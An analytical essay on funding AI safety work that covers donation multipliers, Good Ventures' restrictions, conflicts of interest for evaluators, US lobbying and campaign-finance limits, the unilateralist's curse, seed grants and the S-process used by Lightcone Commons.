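On 1 October 2025 Berger updated his post to say that Good Ventures would now consider digital minds research recommended by Open Philanthropy, about 16 months after ruling it out. It would also consider, case by case, a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work and a couple of smaller areas such as macrostrategy, the study of which broad questions matter most for humanity's long-term future. Berger didn't consider this a huge change in practice, because he could already send more of these projects to other donors. *Digital Minds in 2025*, a review of the field, cautiously listed Good Ventures as a funder that "appears now open" to the subject.

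In the same month, Coefficient Giving, which advises Good Ventures, published its claim about multipliers of 2 to 5. The first reason it gave was that Good Ventures passes over some projects. Good Ventures was then starting to narrow that source of the multiplier.

Moskovitz has since given his own money to much of the community he had stepped away from. He has given to MIRI, one of the oldest rationalist organisations, and to SFF's main 2026 round, and he also funds Lightcone Commons, the platform Habryka runs. Its launch post, *Lightcone Commons* (2026), lists $10 million from him over the first year if the first round goes well.

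Good Ventures can keep its restrictions under this arrangement, because funders on the platform keep full control of their money and decide which evaluators, if any, to rely on. But they can't veto one another's grants, so if Moskovitz refuses to fund a project, Tallinn can still fund it in the same round. This is close to what Moskovitz asked for in 2024, when he hoped that more donors would share the responsibility.

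Other funders have grown as well. The Survival and Flourishing Fund reported recommending $34.3 million in 2025, up from $19.4 million in 2024. On Manifund's figures, funders other than Coefficient Giving supplied 28% of the listed money in 2025 and will supply 46% in 2026. If an excluded group could apply to all of these other funders, the formula would give a *v* of 1.5 to 2.8 for 2025 and only 1.3 to 1.9 for 2026, using the same values of η.

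The real figure will be different for many groups, because nearly a third of the other funders' money in 2026 is supposed to come from the OpenAI Foundation, which may have no interest in LessWrong or in research on agent foundations. Leaving out the foundation's money raises the 2026 range to between 1.3 and 2.2.

More money doesn't lower the bar for funding if the number of good projects rises just as fast. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who has advised SFF since 2021, reports in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* that SFF's 2026 round had more money to give than his earlier rounds but also "much better funding opportunities". He doesn't put a number on the change.

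### Whether the excluded work is as good

The formula assumes that the excluded area is as good as the others would be with the same funding. Suppose the area has access to 25% of the money and η is 0.5. If it is only half as good, the multiplier falls from 2 to 1, and a dollar given there does no more good than a dollar added to Good Ventures' budget. Todd's estimate of the bar avoids this assumption because recommenders compare actual projects, but a recommender who likes a neglected kind of work may overrate it.

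Moskovitz's account gives some reason to think that the excluded areas were worse. He said he had looked for areas that combined "low conviction" with the greatest potential for trouble, and low conviction is partly a judgement about merit. But Open Philanthropy's staff had studied some of these areas and wanted to fund them. Good Ventures also told the affected grantees that its decision didn't reflect the value of their work, though funders tend to say this when they end a grant. Good Ventures' return to digital minds is better evidence, since a funder would be unlikely to come back so soon to an area it thought was poor.

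The area may have improved in the meantime. Longview noted in its 2025 announcement that Anthropic had devoted 22 of the 123 pages in its Claude 4 report to the models' possible moral status.

A donor also needs to know whether the problems that deterred Good Ventures would affect only Good Ventures or the whole field. Moskovitz's stress and lack of time wouldn't matter if somebody else made the grant. Some of his other concerns apply no matter who the funder is. He worried that digital minds research would lead people to think that AI is dangerous only if it becomes conscious, as in the *Terminator* films. If he was right, the research makes AI safety harder to explain. A grant that does 3 units of good and 2 units of harm to the rest of the field per million dollars has a multiplier of 1, not 3.

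Moskovitz thought that having several funders would sometimes reduce some of these shared costs. One commenter expected the opposite, because other funders might worry less than Good Ventures about harming the wider movement.

Habryka doubted that digital minds research would cause much embarrassment. He also thought that unusual work, including MIRI, LessWrong and research on wild animal suffering, had helped attract donors such as Tallinn, McCaleb and Vitalik Buterin, the co-creator of Ethereum. Moskovitz believed that the movement's expansion was part of the reason it had become less appealing to other funders. Neither had data, but their disagreement matters a lot to anyone calculating a multiplier, because a gift to unusual work might attract the next big donor or put that donor off.

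Even if the excluded work is excellent, other donors may fund it first. SFF had planned to give $5–15 million in 2024 but gave over $19 million because there was so much worth funding. Todd's article publicised the same gaps, and one reader replied that it had persuaded them to sell an extra $200,000 of OpenAI shares to donate sooner. Todd expected other donors to cover the most pressing gaps within a couple of years.

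Returns diminish especially quickly in small fields. Suppose a field gets $1 million a year and would get $4 million if Good Ventures took part. With an η of 0.5, the first extra dollar has a multiplier of 2. But a $1 million gift doubles the field's income, so its last dollar has a multiplier of 1.4, and the average is about 1.7. If two donors each give $1 million without knowing about the other, the average across both gifts is about 1.5.

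Digital minds research may already be in this position. Three funders joined to support it in 2025, and Good Ventures is willing to return to the field. The Astera Institute also plans to spend at least $600 million over ten years on neuroscience, including research on how the brain produces conscious experience. Most of that money won't go to questions about AI, but 1% of it would be at least $6 million.

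Donors can avoid some of this crowding by comparing plans before they give. On Lightcone Commons, funders who want to support the same project divide the cost in proportion to their budgets. If Tallinn brings $10 million and Moskovitz $5 million, and both want to fund a $300,000 project, Tallinn pays $200,000 and Moskovitz pays $100,000. If Moskovitz doesn't want to fund it, Tallinn pays the full $300,000. A new funder can simulate these splits before committing money, to see whether a gift would pay for something that nobody else will fund or mostly reduce what Tallinn and Moskovitz pay.

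## Policy and oversight work, where it matters who pays

The formulas so far assume that a dollar buys the same amount of work whoever gives it. That is roughly true of bed nets, which protect a child equally well whoever pays for them. Coefficient Giving says money is less interchangeable in policy work, because a group has to persuade people who may ask who funds it.

Its two examples are right-of-centre groups, which benefit from recognisably right-of-centre funders, and groups that work on European policy, which benefit from recognisably European ones. Good Ventures has been willing to consider more right-of-centre AI policy work since October 2025, so some right-of-centre groups may now be able to get its money. But if a Republican senator's staff think of Moskovitz as a left-wing billionaire, his money may help those groups less than someone else's would.

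A grant can make a group less effective. Suppose a conservative think tank has $4 million from donors its audience trusts, and Good Ventures offers another $1 million. The think tank could do 25% more work, but if it loses 30% of its audience by accepting the grant, its total effect falls to 1.25 × 0.7, or about 88%, of what it was.

The right donor can also do good without adding to a group's budget. Suppose the think tank's $4 million comes entirely from Good Ventures and does 4 units of good, or one unit per $1 million, the same rate as Good Ventures' marginal dollar. A conservative foundation then gives $1 million, and Good Ventures cuts its own grant by $1 million. If the new donor's name makes the group 20% more persuasive, the same $4 million now does 4.8 units of good, and Good Ventures' freed $1 million does another unit elsewhere. The multiplier is 1.8, whereas the earlier formula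 always gives 1 when Good Ventures offsets the whole gift.

The 20% figure is invented, and a real group would struggle to measure it. The gain also depends on people knowing who the donor is, because an anonymous gift from a conservative doesn't help a group show that it has conservative support.

### How opponents have used funding ties

Politico published the best-known attack, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, in October 2023. Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The article argued that this network was putting "AI apocalypse" at the top of the agenda, which could crowd out other worries and benefit the leading AI companies with ties to the network. Lazzaro (2023) wrote in Fortune that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence across Washington".

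The fellows came through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which trains people with technical expertise and helps them find one- or two-year placements. A profile of Horizon in The Chronicle of Philanthropy noted that its first funder had also been an early backer of OpenAI. The Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative outlet, retold Politico's story but called Open Philanthropy "left-wing billionaire-backed". Readers could therefore object to the same fellowships as serving either Silicon Valley or the left.

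The story was still in the press in 2025, when the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* traced Horizon to Open Philanthropy, which had given it $2.9 million to get started.

In 2026 The Dossier, a partisan newsletter, accused Humans First, a group trying to reach conservatives, of being a fake grassroots organisation built to infiltrate the right. It pointed out, among other things, that staff of the Center for AI Safety had founded Humans First and that the center had received more than $12 million from Coefficient Giving. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, shared the article in a post that drew over 21 million views, and Elon Musk called its findings "troubling".

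The Center for AI Safety was getting nothing from Open Philanthropy in 2024, so at least some of that $12 million was probably given earlier. If so, finding new donors isn't enough to stop people associating a group with its former funder. The Dossier considered NBC News's article on the dispute sympathetic to Humans First. It dismissed the article partly because the reporter's salary is paid by the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which has also received money from Coefficient Giving.

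METR came under attack that September after Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators such as METR the same kind of access as employees. Kevin Bass, a blogger, replied with a long post that drew nearly 5 million views. He claimed that Anthropic's evaluator depended on Anthropic's success, because Moskovitz's Anthropic shares help to fund Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving, which support METR.

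Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* repeated the accusation without checking it, but included some replies. Moskovitz said the shares were "entirely in our foundation" and that he got no personal benefit from them. Berger said the shares hadn't literally gone to Coefficient Giving. Neither Coefficient Giving nor Good Ventures appears on METR's list of named funders, so a central link in Bass's argument is doubtful.

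Moskovitz's answer deals with personal profit, but a foundation can also have a financial interest in a company. Forbes estimated that the donated holding was at most 0.8% of Anthropic, which would be worth up to $7.7 billion at the May 2026 valuation of $965 billion. The Good Ventures Foundation reported total assets of $10.1 billion in its latest available tax filing. If Anthropic does well, Good Ventures can give away more. An evaluator of Anthropic would have good reason to consider this interest before taking Good Ventures' money, though it doesn't show that any grantee has softened a finding.

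Replacing Good Ventures with another funder from the same circles doesn't necessarily make a group look more independent. The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, an opinionated investigation in a student paper, criticized the advocacy group Encode AI over its funding from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute. It linked both funders to Tallinn, and through him to effective altruism. Some of its other evidence was very thin, such as one campaigner's talk at an effective altruism conference in 2016. But a group that took Tallinn's money to look less dependent on Moskovitz would have gained no credibility with this author.

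These articles show that opponents look for funding ties and sometimes reach a large audience, but not how many legislators changed their minds. Politico's article didn't stop Horizon, which was still placing fellows two years later. Such attacks may matter more for a new group, which has no record that people can judge it by.

### What evaluators and watchdogs will accept

Some organisations turn down money because of where it comes from. The AI Now Institute studies and often criticises the power of technology companies. Its policy, as quoted by Longterm Wiki, is to refuse corporate donors, "including the tech industry we aim to hold accountable".

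METR's ban on donations from AI company employees goes further, because it covers individuals. Its *Why donate?* page also rules out donations made "at the direction of" those employees. Without this rule, an Anthropic researcher could put money in a donor-advised fund (an account at a charity that pays out on the donor's advice) and ask the charity to send it to METR.

Some cases are harder to judge under the rule. An employee might give to a pooled fund whose managers later choose METR on their own. METR takes money from pooled funds, and the employee hasn't directed the grant, so the wording seems to allow it. Or an employee could agree to support a friend's favourite charity if the friend supports METR. No lab money would reach METR, but it would still gain a donation that an employee arranged.

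AI companies give METR "significant free tokens", meaning free use of their models, which it uses for its evaluations, research and engineering. METR says that in its reports on companies it discloses any conflicts of interest it can't remove. According to its conflict policy, as quoted by Protos, METR has never taken payment for an assessment that identifies a company.

Critics think money is only part of the problem. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff for the job and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to AI company employees and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would normally have a conflict of interest. A grant from another foundation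 could pay for more staff, but it wouldn't give METR new powers or remove these social ties.

Other organisations have decided to take the money. Epoch AI takes funding from large AI companies as well as from donors, and created a mathematics benchmark with OpenAI. It lists these relationships openly. Such ties may do less harm to a group that publishes data others can check than to one whose readers have to trust its verdict on a company. Transformer, an AI news site published by the Tarbell Center, takes a similar approach to philanthropic money. In its *Editorial standards and ethics*, the site promises to disclose the connection when it reports on its funders and says they have no say over its stories.

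Refusing donations makes it harder for METR to hire researchers, because it competes for them with AI companies. Barnes, its founder, wrote that hiring was the main limit on METR's work, and that fundraising partly limited hiring because the companies' pay was "skyrocketing". The donors most able to help METR match that pay are often the ones whose money it can't accept.

### When the new money comes from AI companies

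Much of the new philanthropic money in AI safety is tied to the companies that evaluators study. Manifund expects the OpenAI Foundation to be the second-largest funder in 2026, and Anthropic's staff are likely to become large donors. METR's published rule doesn't mention the OpenAI Foundation, but the reasoning behind it would also exclude money from a stake in OpenAI.

This can make donors with no ties to AI companies especially valuable to evaluators, but evaluators can also benefit from the new money without accepting it. Suppose unconnected donors give $100 million to technical research and $20 million to evaluators, and donors from AI companies then add $50 million, all of it for technical research. The unconnected donors can move up to $50 million from research to evaluators, and research will still have at least its original $100 million. The restriction doesn't reduce what the field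 can fund as long as the unconnected donors have enough money to move and are willing to move it.

Whether unconnected donors have enough money depends on who counts as unconnected. Without the OpenAI Foundation, Manifund's 2026 total is still $1.6 billion. If the Anthropic shares also disqualify Good Ventures, Coefficient Giving's $1 billion is excluded too, and only about $600 million remains, or roughly a third. Some of that will have come from AI company staff through other funds.

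Donors may also be slow to change what they fund. A foundation that has spent years learning about technical research won't necessarily want to fund evaluators instead, and might not be good at choosing them. In that case, a new unconnected donor could have a high multiplier by funding an evaluator that has run short of money it can accept.

METR doesn't look like one of those, since it announced $71 million in new commitments over six months in 2026 despite its rule. The best opportunities are probably smaller watchdogs, or evaluators without METR's reputation, that face the same restrictions and have no backer like the Audacious Project.

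### American limits on lobbying money

Tax law bars some money from political work, whoever the donor is. A charity under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code can accept tax-deductible donations, but it can't support or oppose candidates, and it can do only limited lobbying, which means trying to influence legislation. Publishing balanced research and commenting on a regulation that a federal agency is writing don't count as lobbying.

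Many charities can choose a numerical limit on their lobbying that the IRS calls the expenditure test. A charity may spend 20% of the first $500,000 of its budget for charitable work on lobbying, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000 and 5% of the rest, up to a total of $1 million. A think tank with a $5 million budget can therefore spend $400,000, or 8%. A charity reaches the $1 million ceiling when its budget is $17 million, and donations beyond that don't increase the amount it can spend on lobbying.

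Private foundations face stricter rules. They pay a penalty tax if they lobby or earmark a grant for lobbying, although they can give general support to a charity that does some lobbying. "Social welfare" organisations under section 501(c)(4) can lobby without limit. They can also take part in elections, as long as that isn't their main activity, but donors get no tax deduction for supporting them.

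Donors can't deduct gifts to a lobbying group as they can gifts to a charity. Suppose the deduction would save a donor 35 cents per dollar. Giving $1 million to a charity then costs them $650,000 after tax, while a lobbying group would receive only $650,000 for the same cost. A dollar at the lobbying group must therefore do about 1.54 times as much good as a dollar at the charity to break even. If it does twice as much good as Good Ventures' marginal dollar, the donor does 2 × 0.65, or 1.3, times as much good as they would by adding to Good Ventures' budget.

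Donors who have already put their fortunes into a foundation can't take the money back out to avoid these rules. Lobbying money is therefore scarcer than charitable money, and someone who still holds their wealth personally may find good political projects that large foundations can't fund.

### A thousand donors and one super PAC

The rules for candidates go further and limit how much each person can give. For the 2025–26 elections, the Federal Election Commission (FEC) caps an individual's gifts to a candidate for Congress at $3,500 per election. The primary and the general election count separately, so one donor can give $7,000 to each candidate. Moskovitz and Tuna together can give $14,000, the same as any other couple.

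A thousand donors can each give the same candidate $7,000, for a total of $7 million. A billionaire can't replace them by giving a thousand people the money to pass on, because federal law bans contributions in someone else's name. The number of willing donors therefore matters more here than how rich they are, and a dominant funder can't offset another donor's gift by more than its own $7,000. Foreign nationals who aren't permanent residents can't give at all.

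Employees of AI companies have started donating to political candidates. Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms* found 302 donations from Anthropic employees, totalling more than $880,000 by the end of March 2026. Donors gave about $12,500 each on average, so there were roughly 70 of them. If all 70 gave one candidate the $7,000 maximum, the candidate would get $490,000. There is no cap on a person's total donations to candidates, so each could also give $7,000 to any number of others. Anthropic said its employees were giving as private citizens.

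Super PACs, political action committees that spend independently of candidates, can accept unlimited donations. Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) describes the largest gifts to Leading the Future, a group that opposes restrictive AI rules. OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna gave $25 million. Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and their venture capital firm gave a combined $50 million. About 10,700 people would have to donate the legal maximum to give one candidate that $75 million directly.

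Leading the Future was trying to influence at least 48 congressional races, so the $75 million comes to about $1.6 million per race. Around 220 people each giving the legal maximum could match that, which sounds achievable in one race but much less so in all 48.

A dollar to a campaign is usually worth more than a dollar to a super PAC. The candidate can spend it on staff or rallies and control the message, while a super PAC can't coordinate its advertising with the campaign. Broadcasters must also charge candidates their lowest rates in the weeks before an election. But a rich donor can still use a super PAC to get around the cap on campaign donations. If a campaign dollar is worth three super PAC dollars, one donor could match $7 million in campaign donations from a thousand people by giving a super PAC $21 million, which is less than the Brockmans gave.

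Donors who want stricter rules can use the same route. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* describes Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) that supports AI safeguards and sends money to three super PACs. Its only publicly disclosed donor was Anthropic, which gave $20 million on the condition that the group not use it to influence federal elections. The group had also passed at least $5.5 million to its super PACs, which must have come from undisclosed donors because Anthropic's money couldn't be used that way. Public First Action declined to comment on its donors. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher who had openly given $500,000 to one of the PACs, said the arrangement "seems pretty standard".

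Transformer found the group's secrecy about its donors ironic because Public First Action campaigns for AI companies to be more transparent. (Transformer's publisher got most of its funding from Coefficient Giving as of 2025, according to Protos.) Secrecy may protect donors from attacks, but the group loses the benefit of a recognisable donor. For example, it can't reassure a conservative legislator by pointing to conservative donors it won't name.

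In *The Flood*, Leicht worries that visible money can also do harm. He expects AI company employees to bring a lot of new money into American AI politics, where only a handful of advocacy groups are ready to use it. He thinks that if most of it goes to those groups, it will raise suspicion and rouse opponents. Heavy spending by industry has already led some candidates to avoid talking about AI. Leicht wants donors to support a wider range of groups that can reach politicians in both parties.

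A hundred Anthropic employees backing one candidate could run into this problem, since FEC records list the employers of people who give more than $200. Each donation would be legal and within the limit, but an opponent could add them all up and present the total as Anthropic's money.

### Different donors with the same adviser

Coefficient Giving advises more than 20 individual donors who give significant amounts to AI safety. In policy work it usually helps them give separately instead of pooling their money, so that each grantee can name the donor who suits it best. This preserves the visible variety of donors that policy groups need, but it doesn't necessarily mean that 20 different people are deciding which groups deserve support.

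One way to measure how many independent decision-makers a group depends on for money is to square each one's share of the group's income, add up the squares and divide 1 by the result. For ten equal donors who decide separately, the figure is 1/(10 × 0.1²), which is 10. If seven of them follow the same adviser, that adviser effectively controls 70% of the money, and the figure falls to 1/(0.7² + 3 × 0.1²), or about 1.9, even though the group's website may still list ten donors.

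This overstates the problem if donors often reject the advice. A conservative donor might ask Coefficient Giving for ten options and fund the one its staff like least. But many people hire an adviser because they don't have time to investigate grants themselves, so they will probably accept most recommendations.

Funding that is diverse in name only can still help a group persuade people. A European legislator may care that a think tank's money comes from a European family and not mind that the family consulted Americans. But the benefit is fragile if the family was chosen mainly for its nationality. If an American adviser found the think tank, wrote the case for the grant and matched it with a suitable donor, a journalist who discovered this could fairly describe the family as a front.

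Relying on donors who share an adviser is a more serious weakness for an evaluator. METR could replace one large donor with twenty smaller ones and still worry about offending the one adviser they all listen to. To find out how independent its income is, an evaluator could ask each donor who first suggested the grant, and whether the donor would renew it if that person advised against it.

Coefficient Giving says it is glad that Longview and AISTOF advise donors independently of it. A conservative or European donor could go further and hire an adviser from outside the field's usual circles. That adviser would take time to learn which AI safety groups are good, and might choose worse grants for the first year or two.

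## Independent judgement and early grants

A new adviser will make mistakes, but some will probably differ from Coefficient Giving's, so if one wrongly turns down a good project, the other may still support it. A second funder can therefore add value even if its judgement is no better than the first's.

### What a second opinion is worth

Suppose, using invented rates, that every funder rejects 40% of the good projects it considers and accepts 5% of the harmful ones. Suppose also that the funders' mistakes are independent, so one funder's error about a project doesn't make another's more likely. The chance that three funders all reject a good project is 0.4³, or 6.4%. The chance that at least one accepts a harmful project is 1 − 0.95³, or 14.3%.

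| Number of funders | All of them reject a good project | At least one accepts a harmful project |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 5% |
| 2 | 16% | 9.8% |
| 3 | 6.4% | 14.3% |
| 5 | 1% | 22.6% |

The second funder cuts the chance of missing a good project by 24 percentage points, and the third by less than 10. But the third adds nearly as much risk of funding a harmful project as the second did.

Each later funder also chooses from a worse pool. If 90 of 100 proposals are good and 10 are harmful, the first funder accepts 54 good ones and, on average, half a harmful one. Harmful proposals then make up 21% of what is left, instead of 10%. The second funder adds about 22 good projects and the third about 9, and each also adds nearly half a harmful one. Adding the third funder is therefore worthwhile only if one harmful project does less harm than the benefit of about 19 good projects. That threshold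 is 108 good projects for the first funder and would be 8 for a fourth.

Most bad grants in AI safety are probably useless rather than harmful, so they waste only the money spent on them. Funders also turn down projects they like. In one round of Lightspeed Grants, a sister scheme to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), an evaluator found $15–20 million of grants that met their usual standard but expected the round to distribute only $5–10 million. A second funder could have helped even if it agreed with the first about every project.

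### When funders make the same mistakes

The table above assumes that the funders judge independently. Suppose instead that all three reach the same verdict for the same reasons on a fraction *ρ* of projects, and judge the rest independently. The correlation between any two funders' decisions is then *ρ*, and the chance that all three miss a good project is 0.4*ρ* + 0.064(1 − *ρ*).

| Correlation (*ρ*) | All three reject a good project | At least one accepts a harmful project |
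|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.4% | 14.3% |
| 0.5 | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| 0.8 | 33.3% | 6.9% |
| 1 | 40% | 5% |

With a correlation of 0.5 between their judgements, three funders miss more good projects than two independent funders would. With a correlation of 1, they miss as many as a single funder would. Correlation also reduces the extra risk of funding harmful projects, because it is less likely that one funder will back a project the others reject.

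Grant programmes can draw on the same donor's money and still assess applicants independently. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) and Lightspeed Grants once ran rounds at the same time with similar applicants, and Jaan Tallinn was the largest funder of both. But SFF notes that they used different groups of recommenders, so an applicant that one group misjudged could still impress the other.

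It is also common for separate funders or evaluators to share a manager or an institution. Caleb Parikh heads the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) and manages the ARM Fund, which appear as separate funders in the first round of Lightcone Commons. Two of the platform's evaluators, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, come from MIRI. They may well disagree about particular grants, but dividing money between them wouldn't protect a donor from MIRI's blind spots.

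Funders' wealth can also rise and fall together. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Tallinn's and Moskovitz's money is heavily exposed to AI, as the OpenAI Foundation's and AI company employees' money obviously is. If AI companies lost most of their value, all four sources might shrink at once, even if the people in charge of them think differently.

### The unilateralist's curse

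Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named the problem with letting many people act on their own judgement the *unilateralist's curse*. If any member of a group can take an action that affects everybody, the most optimistic member decides whether it happens. As the group grows, its most optimistic member is more likely to be badly wrong, even if everyone is careful and means well.

Suppose a project would do harm equal to the typical error in a funder's estimate of its value (one standard deviation, if the errors follow a bell curve). A single funder has a 16% chance of thinking the project is good. The chance that at least one funder thinks so is 40% with three independent funders and 82% with ten. If the harm is three times as large, the chance that at least one of ten funders approves the project is only about 1%. The curse therefore matters most for projects whose harm is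 hard to see, such as a paper that helps AI companies more than safety researchers, or a campaign that annoys the people it is meant to persuade.

Political work is the most likely place to find examples. Berger wondered in 2025 whether safety advocates had overstepped and contributed to the backlash against AI regulation the year before. He thought the original version of a Californian AI bill had mobilised at least some thoughtful and influential opponents. He wasn't sure how much of the opposition was avoidable, but everyone who wanted safety rules had to deal with it, including those who had advised against the bill.

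Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg conclude that people in this position should be more reluctant to act alone, share what they know where they can, and sometimes accept the group's decision over their own. One way to do this is to require more than one supporter. If a project needs approval from two of the three funders in the model, the chance that a harmful one gets through falls from 14.3% to 0.7%. But the chance of missing a good project rises from 6.4% to 35.2%, which is only slightly better than with a single funder. LTFF worked roughly like this in one early round, when almost every grant had at least two fairly strong supporters among the managers.

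A donor does better to find out why other funders rejected a project than to give them a veto. If Coefficient Giving rejected a project because nobody had time to investigate it, the rejection is no evidence against the project. But if three funders investigated it and independently concluded that it would do harm, a fourth needs a good reason to think they all missed something.

### A mistake that Open Philanthropy admitted

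Open Philanthropy's slow growth in funding for technical safety research is the clearest example of an error that other funders could correct. Berger admitted that its roughly $50 million in 2024 was too little and gave several explanations, which have different implications for other donors.

One was staffing. Open Philanthropy searched for a senior outsider with technical experience to run the programme, failed to find one, and gave the job to Peter Favaloro late in 2024. A funder that already had a competent grantmaker could have continued without interruption. Information security, which includes stopping thieves from copying an AI model, had a similar problem. Berger wrote that Open Philanthropy had recognised its importance early but that nobody on staff was clearly responsible for it. By late 2024, Parikh at LTFF was one of the few people trying to build the field.

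The other explanation was that the funder was disappointed with what earlier technical grants had achieved and failed to notice that better AI models were making the research more useful. Another funder looking at the same results might have been just as disappointed. In terms of the model, a mistaken view about a whole area can easily spread to other funders, unlike a staffing gap.

AISTOF, whose independence Coefficient Giving welcomes, had been choosing its own grants since 2023, but it was too small to fill this gap. Even in 2025 it gave only about $15 million, less than a third of what Open Philanthropy had committed to technical research in its slow year. A small fund can support particular projects that a large one has missed, but it can't do much about a shortfall of tens of millions of dollars.

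A few months before Berger wrote about the gap, LTFF told donors that Open Philanthropy funded little technical work compared with its other grants against global catastrophes, and that its typical grants were too large for many individual researchers. LTFF was asking for money at the time, so it had a reason to emphasise the gap, but Berger's later account supports the claim about technical work.

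A donor who acted on that warning in 2024 would have had a good chance of a high multiplier. That advantage probably shrank as Open Philanthropy began to catch up.

### Small grants that come before large ones

A small early grant, or *seed grant*, can keep a project alive until a large funder is ready to support it. Its value depends on what the large funder would have done otherwise. Suppose a donor makes a seed grant of *s* dollars, and a large funder may later give the project *L* dollars:

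- *p* is the chance of the large grant if the project gets the seed money.
- *q* is the chance of the large grant if it doesn't.
- *v* is the value of a seed dollar, and *w* the value of a dollar from the large grant, both compared with the large funder's marginal dollar.

The seed grant raises the chance of the large one by *p* − *q*. Because the large funder takes the money from its other grants, the gain on each of those dollars is only *w* − 1. The multiplier is therefore:

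**multiplier = *v* + (*p* − *q*) × (*L*/*s*) × (*w* − 1)**

Suppose a $100,000 seed grant might lead to $2 million from the large funder, so *L*/*s* is 20, and that *w* is 1.5 and *p* is 30%. If the project would certainly have failed without the seed money, *q* is 0 and the seed grant adds 3 to the multiplier. If the large funder had a 20% chance of funding the project anyway, the seed grant adds only 1. If the large grant turns out to be an ordinary marginal one, the seed grant adds nothing beyond *v*, even if the donor can truthfully claim to have brought in $2 million.

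MATS has the most impressive growth, but Open Philanthropy, the dominant funder, provided the seed funding itself. The $23.6 million it recommended in May 2025 was 94 times its first grant of $250,000. No other donor had to support MATS until Open Philanthropy noticed it. Other donors came in later. More than two thirds of the fellows in each MATS cohort usually applied to LTFF for money to continue their work, so LTFF was helping people whom Open Philanthropy had already found.

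The order of grants can be misleading, as in MIRI's case. The Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019) records a $50,000 grant to MIRI, and Moskovitz gave MIRI $10 million in 2026. But MIRI was already long established in 2019, had other large supporters in the years between, and published a bestselling book before Moskovitz's gift, so *p* − *q* for the $50,000 was probably close to zero.

EA Grants, an early scheme for individuals and small projects, helped some applicants without paying for their grants. Its *effective altruism grants project update* says that Open Philanthropy decided to evaluate and fund some of them. Some might have approached Open Philanthropy themselves, but a member of Open Philanthropy's staff guessed that each grant took them between 13 and 75 hours, so a large funder would need a lot of staff time to search through many small applications. EA Grants helped these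 applicants by running an open call and taking a first look at their proposals.

LTFF also referred applicants to other funders. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues report two such referrals between January 2022 and April 2023, worth $501,000 in total, alongside 327 grants that LTFF paid for itself, averaging about $37,000. The referred grants were nearly seven times as large on average. The referrals could have been worth more than most of LTFF's own grants if the other funders wouldn't otherwise have heard of the projects, but if the applicants would have written to those funders next anyway, LTFF only saved them a few weeks.

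These cases offer little evidence that an early donor can take credit for most of what a large funder later gives. A donor can improve the odds by looking for a project that will close before the large funder's next decision and whose work would give that funder new evidence about it. Paying for a six-month trial of whether an idea works meets both conditions, while adding six months to the reserves of a group that already has a grant officer's attention usually doesn't.

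### How the S-process combines people's choices

SFF developed a method called the *S-process* to let several people judge the same projects without having to agree. Lightcone Commons uses it too.

Each evaluator starts by estimating how useful the next dollar would be to each project at different levels of funding. A project's first $100,000 might pay for an excellent researcher and its third $100,000 for a nicer office. The software can use these estimates to allocate any sum. It funds the best project until another dollar would do as much good at the second-best, then funds both until a dollar would do as much good at a third, and so on.

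Funders then do the same with the evaluators. A funder might fund Alice's recommendations until her next ones look only as good as Bob's first, and then divide further money between them. Funders can also include projects in their own rankings. When funders want to support the same project, the software splits the overlapping cost in proportion to their budgets, and whoever wants to give the project more pays the rest.

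Suppose one funder has $600,000 and follows Ana, and another has $300,000 and follows Ben. Ana wants to bring P up to $300,000, then Q up to $200,000, then R up to $150,000, and give any money left over to S. Ben wants to bring P up to $150,000, then R up to $350,000, and give any money left over to T. Each total includes what others give.

| Project | From Ana's funder | From Ben's funder | Total |
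|---|---|---|---|
| P | $250,000 | $50,000 | $300,000 |
| Q | $200,000 | $0 | $200,000 |
| R | $100,000 | $250,000 | $350,000 |
| S | $50,000 | $0 | $50,000 |
| T | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Both evaluators want P to have its first $150,000, so the funders split that sum two to one, and Ana's funder pays the other $150,000 alone. If the funders had given without talking to each other, P would have received $450,000, $150,000 more than either evaluator thought it could use well.

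Ben could cheat by pretending not to like P. Ana's funder would then pay all $300,000, so P would lose nothing. Ben's funder would have $50,000 left for T, his private favourite, but Ana's funder would run out of money before reaching S. GiveWell worried about this waiting game, and Lightcone Commons similarly describes how everyone wants to give last so they can save money for the things that only they care about.

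The platform's main protection is that, by default, every funder and evaluator can see everyone's funding order. Ana would probably notice that Ben had praised P all month and then left it out. Whenever one funder changes a budget or an order, the others can respond. The round ends only when everyone approves their final list. Funders then have two months to pay, and Lightcone Commons bans anyone who doesn't.

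The S-process can fund a project on one person's strong support, rather than averaging everyone's opinions. Q got everything Ana wanted for it even though Ben left it out, while a project that both found merely acceptable might have got nothing. In the error model, this is close to letting any one funder approve a project, so it should miss few good projects but is exposed to the unilateralist's curse. Because Lightcone Commons has no vetoes, it relies on evaluators to read and criticise each other's reasoning. That works less well if an evaluator shares sensitive information about a project with only a few people, as the platform allows, and the project's biggest supporter isn't one of them.

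### The first round of Lightcone Commons

Habryka expected the first round to distribute $15–25 million, with Tallinn's conditional pledge as the largest single sum. He expected the results to be announced by about 23 October 2026. By mid-November, Lightcone Commons had decided the grants and published a report on them.

A good result would be a set of grants that the same funders wouldn't have made separately. The total amount given can't measure that, because the largest named funders were all already giving to AI safety. Lightcone Commons also imported applications from LTFF and Manifund, so some of the winners might have been funded there anyway.

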